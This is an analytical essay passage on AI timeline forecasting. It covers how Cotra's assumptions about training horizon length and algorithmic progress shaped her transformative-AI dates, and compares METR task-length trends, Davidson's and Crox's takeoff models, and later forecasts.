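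Zhao avoids this problem by looking at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task, however much the tasks differ. Requiring two successes should halve the horizon, and requiring four should cut it to a quarter. If the horizon shrinks by less, the failure rate rises as the task goes on. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4. Zhao's own estimates for the five frontier models in METR's original release also point towards a rising failure rate. In the January 2026 data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

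A rising failure rate would matter for training because it may mean that agents lose track of earlier decisions or get trapped by their own mistakes, and they may need long episodes to practise dealing with this. If long tasks were only strings of independent steps, training on single steps with immediate feedback would be enough, which favours short horizons. But Zhao stresses that the same numbers could also arise because human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI, which would not imply that agents need long episodes. METR never gives agents the same task at several lengths. Zhao notes that settling the matter takes controlled experiments that do this or that score errors step by step, such as those of Sinha and colleagues.

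### Tasks that call for judgement

All three explanations concern tasks with a clear test of success. The strongest argument for long horizons concerns work whose quality nobody can judge quickly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common version of this argument, about research taste, the ability to choose promising research questions. On this view, even peer review often can't establish how important an idea is, and only years of use will show it. Language models acting as judges, human ratings and simulated research worlds are not adequate substitutes. The argument describes almost exactly the conditions that make Cotra's effective horizon longer: slow feedback, noisy feedback and proxies that miss what matters.

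METR's November 2026 report included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

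Faisal's account is a little more favourable. It also says that no evaluation was good enough for METR to use, but adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The two accounts are compatible if the bar is lower than METR's standard for using an evaluation. METR had only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, told MIT Technology Review that judgement-heavy tasks are much harder to study "and especially to quantify".

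These results fit the long-horizon view. As Newsroom America also notes, RL has driven the gains in coding and maths, and it is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm. If the short-horizon view explained everything, we would expect a model that can do a week of programming to be reasonably good at judging a page of philosophy.

But the philosophy task is itself short, since a person can read an argument and score it in minutes. People disagree about the score, and waiting a year wouldn't reveal the correct one. This disagreement makes the training signal noisy, which lengthens Cotra's effective horizon but doesn't require any single episode to be long. Developers could deal with the noise by collecting many ratings of short pieces of work.

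Evaluation design is closer to what Cotra had in mind, because the value of an evaluation becomes clear only after researchers have used it for a while. But METR's staff scored the designs without waiting for that. Their scores are the kind of early expert feedback that Cotra suggested as a substitute for the long-run result, though experts are expensive and can score only a limited number of designs. The models may be weak at this task because they have had very little feedback on it, not because the feedback takes too long to arrive. They also improved from clearly below the bar to borderline in about a year, without any known training on year-long episodes.

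A developer could test the two views by training a model on many quick expert ratings of research plans. If the model then chose better projects, as measured by how they turned out years later, short feedback would have been enough. If it only learned to write plans that experts like, that would be much better evidence for long horizons than anything in METR's coding results.

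## How much the assumption moved the forecast dates

A longer horizon pushes back Cotra's forecast date because developers need more time before they can afford the extra compute. The length of the delay depends on how fast compute prices fall, budgets grow and algorithms improve. Cotra spent much less time on these trends than on the training requirement, and she badly underestimated one of them.

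### From compute to dates

For each year, Cotra compared the compute a developer could buy with the compute that training would require. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. According to Epoch AI's summary, she set this limit by looking at megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

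Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise training for a model that doesn't exist yet. She also capped how much algorithms could improve by 2100, and chose different rates and caps for different horizon ranges.

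Combining the six anchors gave a 10% chance that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

A simple calculation with the same assumptions shows roughly when the median for each horizon range would become affordable. It assumes that algorithmic progress starts in 2020, that US GDP is $21 trillion that year and grows 3% a year, and that each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit.

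| Range | Median requirement in 2020 | Time for algorithms to halve it | Limit on improvement | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 3 years | 100 times | 2035 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2043 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2062 |

Cotra's curves flatten gradually instead of stopping at a limit, so her own dates are somewhat later. Her combined median should fall close to the medium-horizon median, because the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, and the earlier half of the medium-horizon distribution brings the total to 50%.

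Moving from short to medium horizons multiplies the compute requirement by about 3,000, as does moving from medium to long, but the first step delays the forecast date by eight years and the second by nineteen. In this calculation, spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2042 and algorithms for long horizons stop improving in about 2047. After that, affordable compute grows by only 36% a year.

Cotra also tried more aggressive and more conservative assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the resulting probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 45% on the aggressive assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 2% on the conservative ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander sped up algorithmic progress, slowed the fall in prices, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP and adjusted the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, while long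 horizons alone gave a 40% chance by 2100. Some of these changes bring the date forward and others delay it, so the small overall shift doesn't show that any one input is unimportant.

### Cotra's 2022 update

Two years after writing the report, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first three involved horizon length.

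The most important change was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough, because much faster AI research would soon produce models that could do the rest. A model for one field could also be smaller than one for every field. Cotra also expected short-horizon training to automate AI research more easily than most other work.

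Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons was meta-learning, which had pulled her median up to several hours. By 2022 she had become less convinced that the first transformative models would need it, though she had seen little evidence that such training took less compute than she had thought. She reasoned that coding models could speed up AI research enormously while doing work close to what they had trained on. There is a lot of code to train on, and code contains much of the reasoning that went into writing it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. Cotra still expected AI to become an efficient learner eventually, but probably after this speed-up had begun.

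This removes the first premise of the argument for long horizons, that a transformative model must learn about as efficiently as a human. It doesn't affect the claim about how much compute it would take to train such a learner. Cotra said in 2022 that it would be evidence of efficient meta-learning if a model trained on various video games then learned a new one decently within a few hours. The later results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to this, though its games take people minutes.

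Cotra also gave significant weight to simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. The midpoint of her short range was 32 seconds, while a language model's horizon is about one second. Using one second lowers the compute requirement 32-fold, which moves the forecast about four years earlier at the growth rate she had assumed for short horizons.

Her other reasons had less to do with the horizon. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She now thought research would speed up as investment grew and AI began to help. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, which had made her forecast almost three years later. She did not list a faster trend in algorithmic progress as a reason in itself, although it later became the most popular explanation of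 her error.

### How later compute models treated the horizon

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 of how AI might speed up its own development. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains, the model starts from Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI, with a median of about 1e35 FLOP. This total already includes the horizon assumption, so anyone who thinks horizons are shorter has to lower the total. The model can't distinguish that change from one made because of a smaller brain estimate.

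Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. His central estimate was that AI able to do 20% of the economy's tasks would need 100 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 1%, and that doing all of them would take a further 10,000-fold increase. Long before AI could do every task, partly capable systems would attract investment and do some of the research. According to Alexander, this feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Epoch AI's later GATE model derived its compute requirement by the same method as Cotra.

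Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, doesn't use a training horizon. *Timelines to Transformative AI* discusses it alongside Cotra's method because both assume that AI will keep improving as developers scale it up. But the Direct Approach considers only text prediction. It estimates how much compute a model needs to write so much like a person that even an ideal judge would have to read a long passage to tell the difference. If the passage is as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work of writing one.

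Length still matters a great deal in this approach, but it is the length of the work rather than the delay before feedback. The number of tokens the judge needs is inversely proportional to the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, so staying almost indistinguishable from human writing over a passage ten times as long requires a gap one-tenth the size. With the exponents DeepMind fitted to its language models in 2022, this takes roughly three million times as much compute, whereas a tenfold longer horizon in Cotra's formula takes only ten times as much. Epoch AI treated the result as an upper bound, since there may be ways to train a model for long work that need much less compute than making its text almost indistinguishable from human writing.

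### Forecasts based on task length

Since METR published measurements in 2025 of the length of tasks that AI can complete, many forecasters have extrapolated that length instead of estimating a compute requirement. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumed that the length would keep doubling every 170 days. On that trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, or 2029, when automating AI research might start to speed up progress substantially. The post expresses little confidence in a four-year extrapolation.

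The milestone now looks closer. If the best models succeed half the time on 40-hour tasks, and their 80% horizon is about a third of that, the 80% horizon is 3.7 doublings away from a working month of 170 hours. Starting from September 2026, it would get there by mid-2028 at 170 days per doubling, or by late 2027 at METR's recent rate of 3.6 months. Redwood Research reversed an earlier prediction in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* and said it expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

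The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, has somewhat later dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the scenario with what happened and gives two medians for the full automation of coding: 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for his co-author Eli Lifland. They expect superintelligence one or two years after that. These dates do not directly replace 2052, because full automation of coding is a lower bar than a tenfold increase in economic growth.

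None of these extrapolations needs a value for the effective horizon length, because the trend already reflects the compute needed to train models for longer tasks. But this only works while that compute requirement grows no faster than before. If week-long tasks need only hour-long training episodes but year-long tasks need year-long ones, growth could slow sharply somewhere beyond the tasks that METR can measure, with no sign of it in the earlier trend.

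### The case against algorithmic progress

The main rival explanation for the late date is that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, not that she misjudged horizon length. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that she got most things right and that the error came from this one parameter. Using figures from a review by John Crox, he says effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. Cotra had assumed efficiency would improve by only about 30% a year.

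Alexander blames the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress on the evidence she used. He says later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. He counts the image-recognition task in the Hernandez and Brown study as easy and frontier AI as hard. But the study still found a 44-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, and Cotra adjusted that rate downward, so her adjustment accounts for part of the error. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

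*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that the algorithmic efficiency of language models grows by a factor of about 2.8 to 4 a year. At a factor of 3, the total gain would have passed Cotra's limit for short horizons, a hundredfold over the whole century, in 2024. It would have passed her thousandfold limit for medium horizons in 2026. If these gains carry over to a transformative model, both her limits and her rates of improvement were too low.

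Alexander also says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. That figure seems too high. Cotra's trends for prices, spending and algorithms multiply to 2.4 times a year for short horizons and 2.6 for medium and long ones after 2025. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's model. The growth forecasts were therefore even further off than Alexander suggests.

However, Alexander leaves out half of Crox's correction. He writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once it has the right growth figures. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), Crox actually made two changes:

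| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12 times a year instead of 2.5 | late 2034 |
| Requirement falls from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios, some of which include a slowdown in growth. The lower requirement comes from a guess that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Based on Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute each level of automation takes, full automation would need about 200,000 times the effective compute those models had used. The lower requirement moved the date further than faster growth did, though Crox calls it the more debatable of the two changes.

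Crox's lower compute requirement is a 5,000-fold reduction, slightly larger than the reduction from Cotra's medium-horizon median to her short-horizon one. Crox didn't derive it from a shorter horizon, but a shorter horizon or a smaller model could explain a reduction of that size. Crox's results therefore don't show that the original compute requirement was right and only the growth rate was wrong.

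### Whether the horizon ranges cancel out

Alexander gives two reasons for thinking that horizons mattered little. One is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast. This is true for the weights Cotra chose, but other weights could give a very different date. In the simple calculation above, a forecaster certain of short horizons would have said 2035, and one certain of long horizons would have said 2062.

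His other reason is that the differences between horizons are minor compared with the roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that the forecast covers. But the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that range.

Fast growth reduces the importance of horizons. Seven orders of magnitude take 17.6 years at growth of 2.5 times a year, 12.6 years at 3.6 times and 6.8 years at 10.7 times. The next table compares the earlier dates with those implied by two constant growth rates, both starting from GPT-3's roughly 3e23 FLOP in 2020.

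| Growth in effective compute | Short median | Medium median | Long median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions, with their limits | 2035 | 2043 | 2062 |
| 3.6 times a year | 2033 | 2040 | 2046 |
| 10.7 times a year | 2027 | 2031 | 2034 |

Correcting the growth rate while keeping medium horizons brings the date forward by twelve years, from 2043 to 2031. Switching from medium to short horizons brings it forward by eight years at Cotra's growth rate, but by only four at the corrected rate. Cotra's slow growth rate therefore delayed the date more than the horizon assumption did, and it also increased the delay caused by that assumption.

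Growth of 10.7 times a year probably can't last until 2034. Crox expects the growth of physical compute to slow after about 2030, when companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars each on new data centres. If effective compute grew only threefold a year from 2030, it would reach the medium-horizon median in 2032 but the long-horizon median not until 2039. The horizon length would then affect the forecast dates more, as it did in Cotra's forecast once spending reached its limit.

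Algorithmic progress and horizon length also overlap. If researchers replaced hour-long training episodes with six-minute ones and got an equally good model, the change would count as a tenfold shorter horizon in Cotra's formula and as a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency in a chart of effective compute. Gains from feedback on individual steps, better reward models and distillation could also count as either. Most estimates of algorithmic progress concern pretraining, where the horizon was already short, so counting shorter horizons as algorithmic progress can't explain the whole threefold annual gain. It could explain more of the progress on long tasks since 2024.

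The way the model handled uncertainty also made horizons stand out. Alexander cites a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra used fixed values for the trends in prices and algorithms when she should have used probability distributions. Because the model gave the horizon a very wide distribution, it was bound to look like the largest uncertainty compared with those trends.

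### Where current models stand

The largest training runs of 2026 used about 1.3e27 physical FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, those runs are equivalent to about 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The short-horizon median is ten times larger than this, the medium-horizon median about 30,000 times larger, and the long-horizon median about 100 million times larger. Under the three estimates of algorithmic progress, the 2020-equivalent compute ranges from 7e29 to 5e30 FLOP, which is all below the short-horizon median.

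A much higher estimate of progress would change the comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. If that rate had continued through 2026, current runs would be equivalent to between 1e32 and 8e33 FLOP, above the short-horizon median but below the medium-horizon one. However, catching up with an existing model is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train on the outputs of stronger models. The estimate also includes post-training, so it may count some of the gains from better feedback on long tasks.

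A forecast can be too late because it underestimates growth, even if its horizon weights are right. With Cotra's weights and actual growth, the median would have been around 2031. Forecasters who now expect AI to automate coding by about 2030 could therefore agree with her about horizons and disagree only about growth. Her weights could also be badly wrong without changing the date much, because when growth is fast, the different horizon ranges give dates only a few years apart.

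The more useful test is how much effective compute it takes to train the first transformative model. At current growth, the largest training runs will pass 1e31 FLOP in about a year. If a transformative model arrives soon after that, most of Cotra's medium range and all but the extreme low end of her long range will have been too high. This wouldn't show whether she overestimated the horizon or the size of the model. If runs reach 1e33 or 1e34 FLOP without producing a transformative model, short horizons will look less likely, but Cotra's distributions are too wide to rule them out.
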